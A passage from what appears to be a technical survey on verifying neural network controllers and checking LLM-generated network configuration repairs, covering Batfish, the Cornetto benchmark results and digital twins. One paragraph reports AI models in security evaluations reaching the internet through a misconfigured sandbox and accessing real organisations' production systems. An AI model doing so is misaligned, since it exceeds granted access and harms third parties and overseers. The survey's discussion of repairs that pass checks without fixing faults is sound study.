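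For Aurora, all three solvers proved all three properties when the check covered the middle 70% of each input's range. Over the full range, one solver found a violation of each property and the others ran out of time. With nine inputs, the middle 70% of each makes up 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of all possible combinations. The excluded parts include the highest latencies and heaviest losses, which are likely after a fault, so the proofs leave out many of the states from which a policy would have to recover. The solvers checked a version of Aurora retrained with ReLUs, because many verifiers can't handle the original's activation function.

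### Verifiers in training and selection

A counterexample shows that a policy is faulty, but retraining may produce another faulty one. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), since renamed *Canopy*, runs a verifier during training. It starts from Orca, a neural policy that adjusts the window computed by TCP Cubic, a conventional congestion controller. The window is the amount of data that may be in transit at once, and Orca multiplies it by a factor between a quarter and four.

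On one test trace, Cubic, the conventional controller, computed windows above 100 to use free capacity, but Orca's learned controller repeatedly cut them to below 50 and left the link underused for a long time. Random errors of at most 5% in the measured delay also made Orca leave much of a link idle.

At each training step, the verifier propagates a range of inputs through the current policy and measures how far the resulting interval extends beyond the allowed outputs. This distance becomes part of the reward. A pass/fail result would give the policy little to learn from, since early in training it would nearly always be a fail. In the scaling example, the interval [−0.15, 0.45] extends 0.15 below the allowed range, although the policy never breaks the rule there. Loose bounds can therefore penalise a policy for the verifier's imprecision, unless the verifier first splits the input range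 into smaller pieces.

Yang and colleagues report that, in the best cases, a policy trained this way for good performance had 78% lower 95th-percentile queueing delay than Orca, with comparable use of bandwidth, and 84% lower delay than Cubic. The method requires running a verifier at every training step, and the researchers trained separate policies for performance and for robustness. Their certificates cover large parts of the input space but not all of it. Because the distance is only one part of the reward, a policy can gain more reward from better average performance than it loses by violating the property.

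Verifiers can also help to choose among finished policies. Amir, Schapira and Katz had noticed that versions of Aurora with similar rewards in training failed on quite different inputs. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, use such differences to predict which policies will cope with unfamiliar conditions. They assume that good policies resemble one another, while bad ones go wrong in their own ways. For two policies N₁ and N₂ and a range of inputs Ψ, a verifier computes the largest disagreement:

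the smallest α such that d(N₁(x), N₂(x)) ≤ α for all x ∈ Ψ

where d is the distance between the two outputs. Each policy's score is its average disagreement with the others. The method removes the quarter of the policies with the highest scores, recalculates and repeats.

In one experiment, the researchers selected 16 versions of Aurora that had all done well in training, where the initial sending rate was at most 1.5 times the link's capacity. They then simulated initial rates of up to eight times the capacity, as might happen if the available bandwidth suddenly dropped, and nine of the 16 did badly. The method removed all nine without using the simulation results, and the policy it finally kept was the best of the 16. In a standard balancing task, it kept three of 16 policies, all among the five that did well. When they replaced the verifier with a faster approximate search, the search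 often underestimated the disagreements, and the method usually kept policies that generalised poorly.

The method's assumption can fail because policies trained with the same reward and simulator can share a mistake. For instance, if DeepRM's preference for job 2 came from its training setup, several copies might agree on it. Agreement helps rank candidates, but it doesn't prove that any of them is right.

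### From single decisions to recovery

diffRL's properties concern one decision at a time. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a policy that always picks the same action satisfies both robustness and monotonicity. Such a policy, like the single-replica autoscalers in the first section, would be useless for recovery.

A recovery property for an autoscaler could follow Dijkstra's two conditions, closure and convergence. Let G be the set of states in which the service has a suitable number of replicas for a constant load. Closure requires that whenever x is in G and T(x, x′) holds, x′ is also in G. This condition covers a single step, so checking it needs only one copy of the network. Convergence requires that no run of k states stays outside G, which is the k-induction query with "good" defined as membership in G. If both conditions hold, the policy reaches a suitable number of replicas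 within k steps and keeps it.

Both conditions need a relation T that describes how the cluster responds, including how long new pods take to start and how far response times fall once they are running. If T is wrong, the proof may not hold for the real cluster. The Aurora proofs largely avoid this problem by assuming that conditions stay excellent or poor whatever the policy does. This makes the query manageable, but it removes the feedback through which a policy would bring the system out of those conditions.

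Apart from DeepRM, the case studies concern congestion control, video streaming and radio capacity. None of them tests recovery from a wrong setting or a broken link. For future work, Zangooei and colleagues suggest FIRM, a policy that adjusts processor, memory and network resources for microservices, and they expect its neural network to be small enough for diffRL. They also cite a 2022 workshop paper by Chakravarthy, Narodytska and colleagues on learned controllers in data centres, which measures the share of sampled states around which a controller's decision is stable. This share is an estimate and does not guarantee stability in the states between samples. diffRL could not yet handle a policy that reroutes traffic after a link failure by choosing among paths, because it requires actions with a natural order and paths have none.

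### Why language-model agents are out of reach

Eliyahu and colleagues wrote that verification in 2021 could handle at most tens of thousands of neurons. Five years later, diffRL still left many queries unresolved for a network of about 100,000 parameters. Large language models have billions of parameters and use softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions, throughout the network. Zangooei and colleagues note that softmax is hard to encode for current verifiers because, unlike ReLU, it does not break down into linear pieces.

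Repeated decisions make the problem much larger. A language model produces a command one token at a time, running the network once per token. An agent that issues 20 commands of 30 tokens each needs 600 linked runs, not counting any reasoning it writes in between. The cluster's replies become part of the agent's input, so the verification query would also need a model of everything the cluster might return.

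Even with faster solvers, the property to verify would be hard to state for a model that reads text. A numeric input such as load can be given a meaningful range, such as 0.6 to 0.8, and a small change in load should have a small effect. In a log, changing port 9090 to 9091 alters one character but may change the correct repair, whereas a completely reworded error message may call for the same repair. The condition on the output is no easier to write, because the same restart command can be harmless on one cluster and cause an outage on another. It is more practical to check the configuration that the model's commands would produce than to verify the model itself.

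## Checking repaired network configurations against a specification

A network's configuration files largely determine where its traffic goes, given the state of its links and the routes that neighbouring networks announce. A program can therefore work out what a repaired configuration will do before anyone installs it. This check works the same way whether an engineer, a hand-written tool or a language model wrote the repair.

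Large operators already check configurations this way, and repair now takes longer than checking. *Astragalus* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied a large cloud provider where misconfigurations caused 35.4% of network incidents over five years. Automatic checks there usually finish within three minutes, but 45.8% of incidents still take engineers more than ten minutes to locate and repair, and the worst took five hours.

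### From configuration files to forwarding behaviour

Batfish is a widely used tool for such checks. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, describe four stages:

1. Batfish reads every router's configuration file and translates it from the vendor's language into a common format.
2. It simulates the routing protocols, given which links are up and which routes outside networks announce. The result is a forwarding table for each router.
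3. It checks a property, such as "web traffic from A reaches B", against those tables.
4. If the property fails, it produces an example packet and traces the packet's path back to the settings responsible.

The second stage repeats until a round changes nothing. For example, suppose three routers, A, B and C, are connected in a row, with an office network behind C. In the first round, C announces the office's addresses to B. In the second, B passes the route on to A. The third round changes nothing, so the simulation stops, and the tables send office traffic from A to B and from B to C. If a line in B's file blocks the announcement to A, A never receives the route and drops packets bound for the office, so the failure appears at A even though the fault is in B's file.

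Tools such as ping and traceroute follow one packet through the live network. Batfish simultaneously checks all the packets that a property covers, using binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing large sets. Its first version left the order of the routing calculations to a general logic solver, and on some networks the simulation never settled or could settle on different results. Brown and colleagues rewrote that stage as ordinary code with a fixed order, which made computing the forwarding tables about a thousand times faster. Batfish can now analyze networks with thousands of nodes in minutes, so it is practical to test several candidate repairs. Because Batfish simulates routers instead of running their software, its results can be wrong where its model differs from the real routers.

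### How Cornetto sets and scores a repair

Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, used Batfish to build Cornetto, a benchmark from ETH Zürich. Its specifications contain four kinds of property, in which r is a router and p is a *prefix*, a block of destination addresses:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Reachability(r, p) | Packets sent from r arrive at p |
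| Isolation(r, p) | No packet sent from r arrives at p |
| Waypointing(r, p, w) | Every packet on its way from r to p crosses router w |
| LoadBalancing(r, p, n) | Packets from r to p are divided among n paths |

Each scenario consists of a network map T, a healthy configuration C_gold, a broken configuration C_broken and the set Φ of properties that C_gold satisfies. The violated properties are

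V = {φ ∈ Φ : C_broken does not satisfy φ}.

The model receives T, C_broken and V, and must produce a configuration that satisfies all of Φ. Its prompt contains neither C_gold nor the list of properties that still hold, so the model has to infer from the files which properties it must not break.

Real configurations are confidential, so Protogeros and colleagues generated theirs for network maps from a public collection. They wrote 27 types of fault, such as a wrong address mask on one link or a filter that denies what it should permit. They used each type on its own and in 50 combinations of two to eight faults, chosen so that every feasible pair of types occurs together at least once. They applied these 77 sets to a small, a medium and a large network, which gave 231 scenarios with 20 to 754 nodes. An average scenario has about 16,000 lines of configuration. On average, the faults change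 0.44% of the lines but 6.8% of the properties. In the worst case, they change almost half of the properties.

To score a repair, Cornetto counts the violated properties that the repair fixed (F), those it left unfixed (U) and the healthy ones it broke (R, for regressed):

fix rate = F / (F + U + R)

regression rate = R / (F + U + R)

Suppose a network has ten properties and a fault breaks four of them, so that routers A, B, C and D can no longer reach a branch office. One of the six healthy properties requires router E's traffic to the payroll servers to pass through a firewall. A model proposes a fix that reconnects A, B and C but not D. The fix also changes a link's weight, which sends E's traffic along a shorter path that bypasses the firewall. With F = 3, U = 1 and R = 1, the fix rate is 3/5, or 60%, and the regression rate is 1/5, or 20%.

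A ping from E to the payroll servers would miss the regression, because a reply still arrives and ping does not check the path. Comparing the repaired files with the healthy ones would show only a tiny difference, since the new link cost may be one number among thousands of lines. Text comparison also penalises a correct repair that uses different commands. Protogeros and colleagues criticise two earlier benchmarks, NetConfEval and NetLLMBench, for relying on such indirect checks.

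The regression rate measures damage relative to the size of the incident. Healthy properties that stay healthy do not enter the formula, so the rate in the example would still be 20% if the network had 10,000 of them. A model that changes nothing has a regression rate of zero, the best possible score. Both rates give every property the same weight, although most operators would worry more about a bypassed firewall than about one lost route.

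### Results for nine models

Protogeros and colleagues gave each model one attempt per scenario, with a retry only if its answer was unreadable. A scenario counts as resolved if the repair fixes every violation and breaks nothing.

| Model | Fix rate (%) | Regression rate (%) | Resolved (%) | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8 | 8.6 | 25.5 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4 | 11.3 | 24.2 | 70.2 |
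| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2 | 13.9 | 18.6 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4 | 5.3 | 22.9 | 65.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2 | 3.5 | 24.3 | 64.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37.2 | 5.4 | 17.3 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 58.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.5 | 4.9 | about 3 | 45.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7 | 2.0 | about 1 | 12.5 |

The paper gives the last two success rates as 0.03 and 0.01. These must be fractions, not percentages, because a single success in 231 scenarios is already 0.4%.

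GPT-5.2, the best model, restored nearly 60% of the network's lost behaviour on average but fully resolved only about a quarter of the scenarios. Claude 4.5 Opus fully resolved almost as many with less than half the regression rate, so an operator who cares mostly about complete and safe repairs might prefer it. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest regression rate because it repaired almost nothing. All nine models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

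Fix rates fell steadily as the networks and their files grew. Most models did worse when they received only the faulty files, so the amount of text probably does not explain the decline on its own. Healthy files probably help because they show which settings the neighbouring routers require. When GPT-5 mini chose its own files, it picked out 82.6% of the faulty routers and its fix rate rose by 5.7 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash picked out only 68.1%, and its fix rate fell by 4.7 points.

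Each model also had to describe the faults in words. Three language models judged these descriptions against the list of injected faults. The diagnosis score combines how many of the real faults a model named with how many of the faults it named were real. Two of the judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus, were also among the nine models tested, which could bias the scores, although the judges had the correct answers.

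When a scenario had more faults, the models named a much smaller share of them, but the faults they named were slightly more likely to be real. Models often found some of the faults, repaired those and stopped. Better diagnoses tended to go with better repairs, but models sometimes identified a problem correctly and still failed to fix it.

### Accidental behaviour in the specification

To generate Cornetto's specifications, Batfish computes the forwarding tables of the healthy network, and an algorithm lists every property of the four kinds that holds there, about 12,700 per network on average. Some of these properties just happen to hold, without being intended. If A's traffic passes through B only because that is the shortest path, the list contains a waypointing property for B, and a repair that uses another equally good path counts as a failure. If the healthy network lets guests reach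 the payroll servers, that access counts as intended, and a repair that blocks it counts as a regression.

This is acceptable in the benchmark because the task is defined as restoring the behaviour of C_gold. On a live network, the operators would have to extract properties from the last configuration that seemed healthy, and those properties would reflect any mistakes in it. They could often reinstall that configuration instead, unless they have since made changes they want to keep.

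Writing properties by hand is difficult too. Brown and colleagues point out that "set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts" has at least four meanings, depending on whether all or only some of the hosts in each set must connect. A strict property can also flag violations that don't matter, such as when the network correctly drops packets with forged sender addresses.

A language model can write the specification as well as the configuration. *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025) describes a design in which GPT-4 turns a user's request into a piece of configuration and a formal specification, and Batfish checks the configuration against the specification. If GPT-4 misreads the request in the same way both times, the check passes, so the design also shows the user concrete examples to establish which behaviour they meant.

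### Repairs that pass without removing the fault

A repair can satisfy every property in the specification and still leave the fault in place. Gu and colleagues tested AED, an older tool that encodes the network and its properties as equations and solves them to find a repair. AED restored reachability in every supported case, but always by adding a *static route*, a fixed instruction for where to send certain traffic. It never corrected the faulty line, so its repairs fail the restoration test even though they pass the specification test.

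Gu and colleagues' own tool, Astragalus, searches for repairs by trial and error, without a language model. It treats each prefix as a test case and gives every configuration line a suspicion score

s = f / √((f + p) × F),

where f and p are the numbers of failing and passing prefixes whose routes involve the line, and F is the total number of failing prefixes. If two prefixes fail, a line involved in both and in one passing prefix scores 2/√(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82, while a line involved in only one failing prefix scores 1/√(1 × 2) ≈ 0.71. Starting with the most suspicious lines, Astragalus tries removing them or copying settings from devices with the same role. A simulator checks each attempt, and the search continues from any attempt that reduces the number of failures.

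Astragalus repaired 97.5% of 1,500 errors injected into a copy of 83 devices from the provider's network, taking seven seconds on average. This rate is not comparable with GPT-5.2's 25.5%, because each case on the copy had a single error and a similar device usually had the correct settings. Astragalus also found valid repairs for seven recent incidents and unwanted changes in the full production network, each in under six minutes.

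In a small artificial network, every repair that Astragalus produced passed the check. However, only 57.6% of the repairs for lost reachability were at the exact location of the injected error, as were 43.9% of those for errors that only changed the traffic's path. Some of the others may be good repairs, since replacing a damaged filter with an equivalent one counts as a miss, but the check can't be used to distinguish these from workarounds.

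A workaround may fail when conditions change. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* (Beckett, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) explains that Batfish analyses a configuration in one specific environment, for example with a particular set of links down. The original Batfish paper, *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (Fogel, Fung and colleagues, 2015), gives the example of a wrongly configured backup path, which does no harm until the main path fails. Cornetto checks each repair in only one environment, so a repair that disables a backup path can get a perfect score. Operators can repeat the check for other link failures, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

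### Returning the findings to the model

A model can also use the details of a failed check to try again. Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, found that GPT-4 alone wrote promising drafts with glaring errors. They used verifiers to locate each error and automatically sent the findings back to GPT-4. With these prompts and some from people, GPT-4 produced verified configurations. It needed about ten automatic prompts for every human one when it translated a Cisco configuration for a Juniper router, and six when it implemented a routing policy on several routers. The method worked only with a specification and feedback specific enough to act on.

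*GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) describes a loop that gives the model more specific feedback. The loop sets up the network in software containers, applies the model's configuration and tests it. Each failure becomes an instruction in the next prompt. If two routers fail to connect, for example, the instruction is to define them as neighbours, and the prompt lists the required settings.

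The most informative experiment on repair comes from the group behind Cornetto. Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, gave models tools to read individual files, edit them, undo edits and run Cornetto's verifier. Averaged over four models, the agents' fix rate was 12% higher than that of the same models answering in one go, and their regression rate was 17% lower. These are the paper's headline figures, but they come from runs with the verifier tool switched off, so they show the value of reading and editing in steps. For GPT-5 mini, Asadli and colleagues also measured the effect of the verifier:

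| Set-up for GPT-5 mini | Fix rate (%) | Regression rate (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 33.9 | 13.3 | $0.018 |
| Up to 30 steps, no verifier | 45.2 | 4.4 | $0.091 |
| Up to 10 steps, with verifier | 28.5 | 2.0 | $0.023 |
| Up to 20 steps, with verifier | 42.7 | 0.9 | $0.050 |
| Up to 30 steps, with verifier | 40.8 | 1.3 | $0.049 |

With 30 steps, the verifier cut the regression rate by more than two thirds but also lowered the fix rate by 4.4 points. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the feedback makes the model more cautious. Some of the drop could also be chance, which they give as one explanation for the small decline between 20 and 30 steps. When GPT-5 mini had the verifier and also received all the files at the start, its fix rate rose to 49.1% and its regression rate stayed at 1.3%. The verifier improved both measures for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, raising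 its fix rate from 18.6% to 20.0% and lowering its regression rate from 5.6% to 2.9%.

The verifier made repairs safer in this experiment, but it did little to help the models find more faults. The agents ran it only two or three times per task and spent most of their steps reading files. They also tended to diagnose faults less accurately than the same models answering in a single response, because they reported more faults that did not exist. An engineer who decides whether to approve a repair based on the agent's explanation could therefore reject a good repair.

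The verifier tool checks exactly the properties that determine the final score. No agent on a live network has such a complete list of properties to check. The measured reduction in regressions is therefore probably close to the largest that such feedback can produce for these models.

Even with this help, some agents submitted repairs that broke properties that had already held, in part because Cornetto scores whatever configuration exists when the agent runs out of steps. An operator can refuse to install any repair that breaks a listed property. This would bring the regression rate to zero for those properties, but more incidents would have to wait for an engineer.

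### Production use at Meta and Alibaba

Meta runs Confucius, a framework in which several language models work together on network management. It connects the models to Meta's existing network validation and adds its own checks against regressions. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Confucius has been in operation for two years and supports more than 60 applications. These figures show that a large operator relies on language models combined with validation, but not how often the checks stop a bad change.

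*Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reported that Alibaba's verifier, Hoyan, had run for more than two years on the company's global network and checked all critical configuration updates there. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reported that Hoyan handled roughly a hundred requests a week and prevented around ten incidents a year. The 2025 paper also said that Hoyan helped reduce the share of network incidents caused by misconfiguration from 56% to 5%. Other improvements may have contributed, and the share could also have fallen because other kinds of incident became more common.

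Alibaba's system BiAn uses language models to locate network failures. In *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that it was 9.2% more accurate than the baseline on 17 months of real cases. Hoyan checks proposed changes, but neither system writes the repair. The best model in Cornetto fell short at that step in three out of four scenarios.

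## Where models of controllers, systems and faults fail

Most validation before deployment depends on a model of the controller, the system or the faults, and a correct proof can mislead if any of these models is wrong. A *controller model* is a simpler program, such as a decision tree, that stands in for a neural policy. A *system model* represents the cluster or network that the agent manages. For example, Batfish checks a repaired configuration on simulated routers, and a proof that an autoscaler settles applies to an assumed cluster. A *fault model* lists what may go wrong.

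### Decision trees fitted to neural policies

Large neural policies are hard to read and often take too long to verify, so engineers sometimes analyse a simpler *surrogate* instead. They run the policy, record its measurements and actions, and fit a decision tree to them. The tree is a series of questions such as "is processor use above 70%?", which a person can follow and a solver can check quickly. For a policy with memory, the surrogate can be an automaton, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them.

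*Fidelity* is the share of decisions on which the surrogate and the policy agree. *ReasonX* (2026) defines it for each leaf of the tree, the end of one chain of questions. This is useful because a tree with high average fidelity can still have leaves with low fidelity. *ReShap* (2026) reports fidelity separately from return, the total reward that a controller earns. The two can differ a lot. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) fits trees to Pensieve, the video policy from the verification section, and finds a set of different trees that perform competitively. So good performance doesn't show that a particular tree makes the same decisions as Pensieve.

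Agreement on 98% of steps sounds close. But suppose that a recovery takes 50 steps and that disagreements are independent of one another. The probability that the surrogate matches the policy from start to finish is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Suppose each recovery takes 50 steps and a model agrees with the real system on 98% of steps. If disagreements are independent, the model would have to agree on about 99.9% of steps to match 95% of recoveries in full. If they are not independent, the share of fully matched recoveries at 98% agreement could be anything from zero, if every recovery contains exactly one disagreement, to 98%, if all the disagreements fall in the same 2% of recoveries.

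Some disagreements between the surrogate tree and the policy are harmless. An autoscaler that adds one replica too many, for example, can remove it 15 seconds later. But a different action also changes the next state, so the tree may enter states that the policy never visited, where nobody has measured how often the two agree. A proof that the tree recovers therefore doesn't prove that the policy does.

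Fidelity also depends on which states are in the record. In a log of 10,000 steps, of which 100 follow a fault, a tree that agrees with the policy on 99% of the ordinary steps and on none of the steps after the fault still scores 98%. In an extreme case, *ReShap* gives no fidelity for one type of surrogate on two video games because the recorded runs contained fewer than two distinct actions. A policy that takes no action on a healthy cluster produces a similar record, and a tree that always predicts no action would match it perfectly.

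A *confusion matrix* counts, for each action the policy took, how often the surrogate chose each action, so it can reveal errors on rare actions that an overall agreement rate hides. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Formula One Race Strategy* (2025) gives one, based on 100 random simulations, for a decision tree that imitates a pit-stop policy. Cars stop on few laps, so a tree that never stopped would agree with the policy most of the time, but the matrix would show that it missed every stop.

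Even a varied record can miss narrow irregularities. For example, diffRL found a sudden jump in allocation in CMARS. A tree fitted to recorded traffic would reproduce that jump only if the record included states on both sides of it.

If the neural network is small enough, engineers can verify it directly and avoid the surrogate. They can also deploy the tree in place of the network, so that a proof about the tree covers the program that runs. The results for Pensieve suggest that this can be done with little loss of performance. Neither option is realistic for a language-model agent.

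### Delays and hidden state in simulators

According to *ScaleBench* (2026), researchers still commonly evaluate autoscalers in simulation, and some never ran their policies on a real Kubernetes cluster. Zhang and colleagues built the simulator in *KIS-S* because existing ones left out container behaviour or could not represent GPU scheduling.

Startup delay is easy to leave out of a model. *InferScale* (2026) measured it on a commercial Kubernetes service running an image-recognition model. A new pod took 21 seconds to become ready, and the full response, from measuring the load to having new capacity, took 60 to 90 seconds. In a separate experiment with a 45-second startup delay, the load jumped from 20 to 120 requests per second. A conventional autoscaler missed its response-time target for 60 of the burst's 61 seconds, while six replicas that were already running met it. A simulator that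 adds pods instantly would not show this failure.

The delay could also make a learned policy add too many replicas. A policy that decides every 15 seconds, like the one in the first section, makes four to six decisions before the first has any effect. If it learned in a simulator without delays, it may add two replicas each time because the service is still slow, requesting eight or more when two would have been enough. Pods that have been requested but are not yet serving are *hidden state* unless the policy's measurements include them. A verifier's model of the cluster, the relation T, must also include these pods, or a proof may rule out sequences that occur in the real cluster.

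*Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving* (2026) uses a simulator only to compare policies and checks absolute timing on real hardware. The hardware test imposed a fixed startup delay of 60 seconds, and the controller forecast demand exactly 60 seconds ahead. Matching the two isolates the benefit of forecasting, but startup times normally vary with downloads and model loading. The test did not measure how the controller performs when its assumed delay is wrong.

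### Traces that contain the old controller's choices

Recorded traffic seems safer than invented traffic, but a recording reflects the decisions of whichever controller was running at the time. Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, studied this bias in video streaming. A conventional simulator replays the recorded throughput, the rate at which data arrived, and updates the viewer's buffer by

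b′ = max(0, b − s/c) + T,

where b is the number of seconds of video in the buffer, s the size of the next piece, c the recorded throughput and T the piece's playing time.

Suppose b is 6 seconds, s is 8 megabits, c is 2 megabits per second and T is 2 seconds. The download takes 4 seconds, and the buffer falls to 4 seconds. But perhaps c was low only because the old controller requested small pieces, which finished before the connection reached full speed. If the larger piece had arrived at 4 megabits per second, the buffer would have stayed at 6 seconds. The simulator would then make the new controller look worse than it is.

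Alomar and colleagues used more than 230,000 sessions from Puffer, a research service that assigns viewers to streaming algorithms at random. They hid the data for one algorithm, BBA, and used a formula to predict its buffer levels from the traces of another, BOLA2. The predicted levels resembled BOLA2's more than BBA's. Replacing the formula with a neural network trained on the traces did not help, because the network still assumed that throughput would be the same as in the recorded sessions.

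CausalSim treats throughput as a function m = F(a, u) of the controller's action a and a hidden condition u, such as the capacity of the connection. Because algorithms were assigned at random, u has the same distribution for every algorithm. CausalSim uses this to estimate u, then calculates the throughput that a different action would have produced.

The researchers used CausalSim to retune a third algorithm, BOLA1, and tested the new version live on Puffer. The conventional simulator had predicted that it would stall 1.34 times as much as BBA, but it stalled only 0.7 times as much, with similar picture quality. An operator who relied on that simulator would have rejected a good change. CausalSim's predicted stall rates were still off by up to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for the conventional simulator.

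The bias is worse in load balancing, where a log records how long a job took only on the server that the old controller chose. In a synthetic version of this problem, the baseline simulator had a median error of 124.3%, and CausalSim reduced the average error by a factor of 5.1.

Records of past outages have the same limitation, since they show how a system responded to the engineers' repair, not how it would have responded to an agent's command. CausalSim's correction is hard to apply to these records because it relies on randomly assigned actions, and few operators would assign repairs at random during an outage. It also assumes that actions do not change the hidden conditions, but a restart that empties a cache does change them.

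Puffer also produced an early field test of learned controllers. Pensieve's designers had trained it in simulation, where it beat the conventional algorithms of the time. In the blinded seven-month trial reported in *Learning in situ* (2019), Pensieve stalled for 0.17% of viewing time, against 0.25% for MPC-HM, a hand-written algorithm, but its picture quality was lower and more variable. Fugu, which learned from Puffer's own traffic, stalled for 0.12% of the time and beat both on all three measures. Fugu's design also differs from Pensieve's, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

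### Digital twins that match for the wrong reasons

A *digital twin* is a simulator that engineers continually update with measurements from a particular live system. Much of the recent work concerns mobile phone networks, where software chooses settings such as transmit power.

*OpenTwin* (2026) compares twins with networks of 4 to 16 radio cells. Before calibration, the median error in the performance measurements was 14.4% to 34.9%, depending on network size. Calibration reduced it to between 2.7% and 6.5%, roughly the difference between two runs of the same simulation with different random numbers. However, only about four of the 11 continuous parameters moved towards their true values, and the rest moved away.

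Wrong parameters can cancel out until an agent changes one of them. Suppose that a twin overestimates both a cell's power and the loss between the cell and a phone by 6 decibels:

| | Power | Loss | Received signal | Signal after the agent sets power to 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cell | 40 | 100 | −60 | −57 |
| Twin | 46 | 106 | −60 | −63 |

The twin reproduces the original signal exactly but predicts that the agent's change weakens the signal by 3 decibels, when the change actually strengthens it by 3.

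A test can also put too little load on a model to reveal its errors. *MIRAGE* (2026) sent 50 megabits per second to each of two phones. The twin's throughput was off by only 1.45% for the phone with a clear line of sight, but was 36.5% too low for the other. Even the close match does not show that the twin has the right capacity, because the real link and the simulated one both carried nearly all the traffic offered. A link that could carry 60 megabits per second and one that could carry 200 would look the same in this test. The difference would matter a great deal after a fault, when traffic shifts to the remaining links.

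*Toward Trustworthy Digital Twins in AI Agent-based Wireless Network Optimization* (2025) tested whether accurate twins produce good agents. It collected 36 hours of data from a live testbed, trained an agent in each of 100 candidate twins and ran all 100 agents on the testbed. Several twins that predicted traffic well still produced poor agents. A fidelity measure designed around the agent's task predicted performance better than ordinary prediction error, which gives equal weight to errors that affect the agent's choice and errors that don't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey, adds that small errors can build up over a series of decisions and that a policy may learn to exploit quirks of the simulator.

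### Errors in network verifiers

A network verifier also contains a model of the system, usually written by hand from standards and vendors' manuals. *Metha* (Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues, 2021) tested three such tools by generating valid router configurations, running each one both in the tool and on virtual routers with the vendors' real software, and comparing the resulting routing tables. It found 62 bugs, 29 of them in Batfish, 30 in NV and three in C-BGP. The developers of Batfish and NV confirmed all 59 of theirs. Ten of the bugs caused crashes, and the other 52 silently produced wrong results.

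In one example, a zone with critical servers had to be unreachable from every other zone. The router at the edge of another zone lacked the filter that should have enforced this, but contained a line left over from an earlier configuration. Batfish wrongly treated this line as dropping the traffic, so it reported that the servers were isolated when they were exposed. An agent's repair could therefore pass this check without adding the filter. Another bug could make a router that was still carrying traffic appear idle and safe to reboot.

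All the bugs that Metha traced depended on one or two configuration features, so its tests cover every pair of features. In Batfish, 1,794 of these tests found 20 bugs, while the same number of randomly generated tests found three. Cornetto uses Batfish for both its specifications and its scores, so a modelling error in Batfish could affect both in the same way and go unnoticed.

Standards are not a reliable source for these models either. In *Self-evolving network verifiers*, Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026) had language-model agents add features to a small verifier and correct it whenever it disagreed with a trusted reference. The agents first followed the published standard for choosing between routes, but the router software FRR applies two of the tie-breaking rules in the opposite order. For one feature, the verifier passed all 316 initial tests after repairs, then failed some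 of the new tests that another agent wrote after reading its code. The final versions passed every test, but the researchers acknowledge that this is weaker than a proof. Batfish was the reference for two of the three features, so the new verifier could have inherited Batfish's errors.

*Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* proposes running the routers' actual software in an emulated network instead of modelling it. This avoids the errors of a hand-written model, but each run covers only one combination of failed links and outside routes, whereas a verifier with a correct model can cover all combinations at once.

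### Faults missing from the list

A proof of recovery usually shows that a system recovers from every fault in a specified set. It does not cover faults outside that set, however similar. Self-stabilisation comes closest to removing the need to specify faults, but even the Renaissance proof excludes errors in the program code. Kivi likewise explores only the events that its users specify.

*Tardis* (Zhou, Benson and colleagues, 2021) shows that recovery designs can miss many software bugs, even ones that researchers already know about. Tardis helps network control programs survive bugs by replacing the input that triggers a bug with a safe equivalent. In tests with 71 realistic, known bugs, it recovered from 77.26% of those injected, more than twice the share for existing designs. Existing designs therefore failed on most of the injected bugs, and Tardis failed on nearly a quarter.

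Alibaba's experience with Hoyan is similar. Yuan and colleagues attribute the remaining network incidents caused by misconfiguration to settings outside Hoyan's scope, such as the maximum packet size. If this limit is too low on one link, a small ping can get through while larger packets are lost. A model that tracks only routes would not detect this problem.

The test environment can also have unlisted faults. Krentsel and colleagues cite a review of 141,006 security evaluation runs with Anthropic's Claude models. In three runs, the models reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and accessed real organisations' production systems, although they had been told that they had no internet access. A trial of a repair agent in an isolated cluster also assumes that the isolation works.

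Operators can estimate the chance that the next incident will be a type of fault missing from their list. Using a formula by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, they divide the number of fault types seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If 12 types appear only once among 100 incidents, the next incident has about a 12% chance of being a type nobody has recorded. The estimate assumes that the mix of faults stays the same, which is doubtful after a major software release or after operators introduce an agent that can cause faults of its own.

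### Calibration, wider ranges and warnings

The most direct way to correct a wrong system model is to keep comparing it with the live system. Hoyan does this every day. In one case, it predicted far too little traffic on a link, and engineers discovered that one vendor's routers treat certain routes as having zero cost. Yuan and colleagues list 16 such vendor-specific behaviours. But more than half of the problems they found over about six months were in the monitoring data, such as missing routes or an outdated network map, so a mismatch alone does not show whether the model or the data is wrong.

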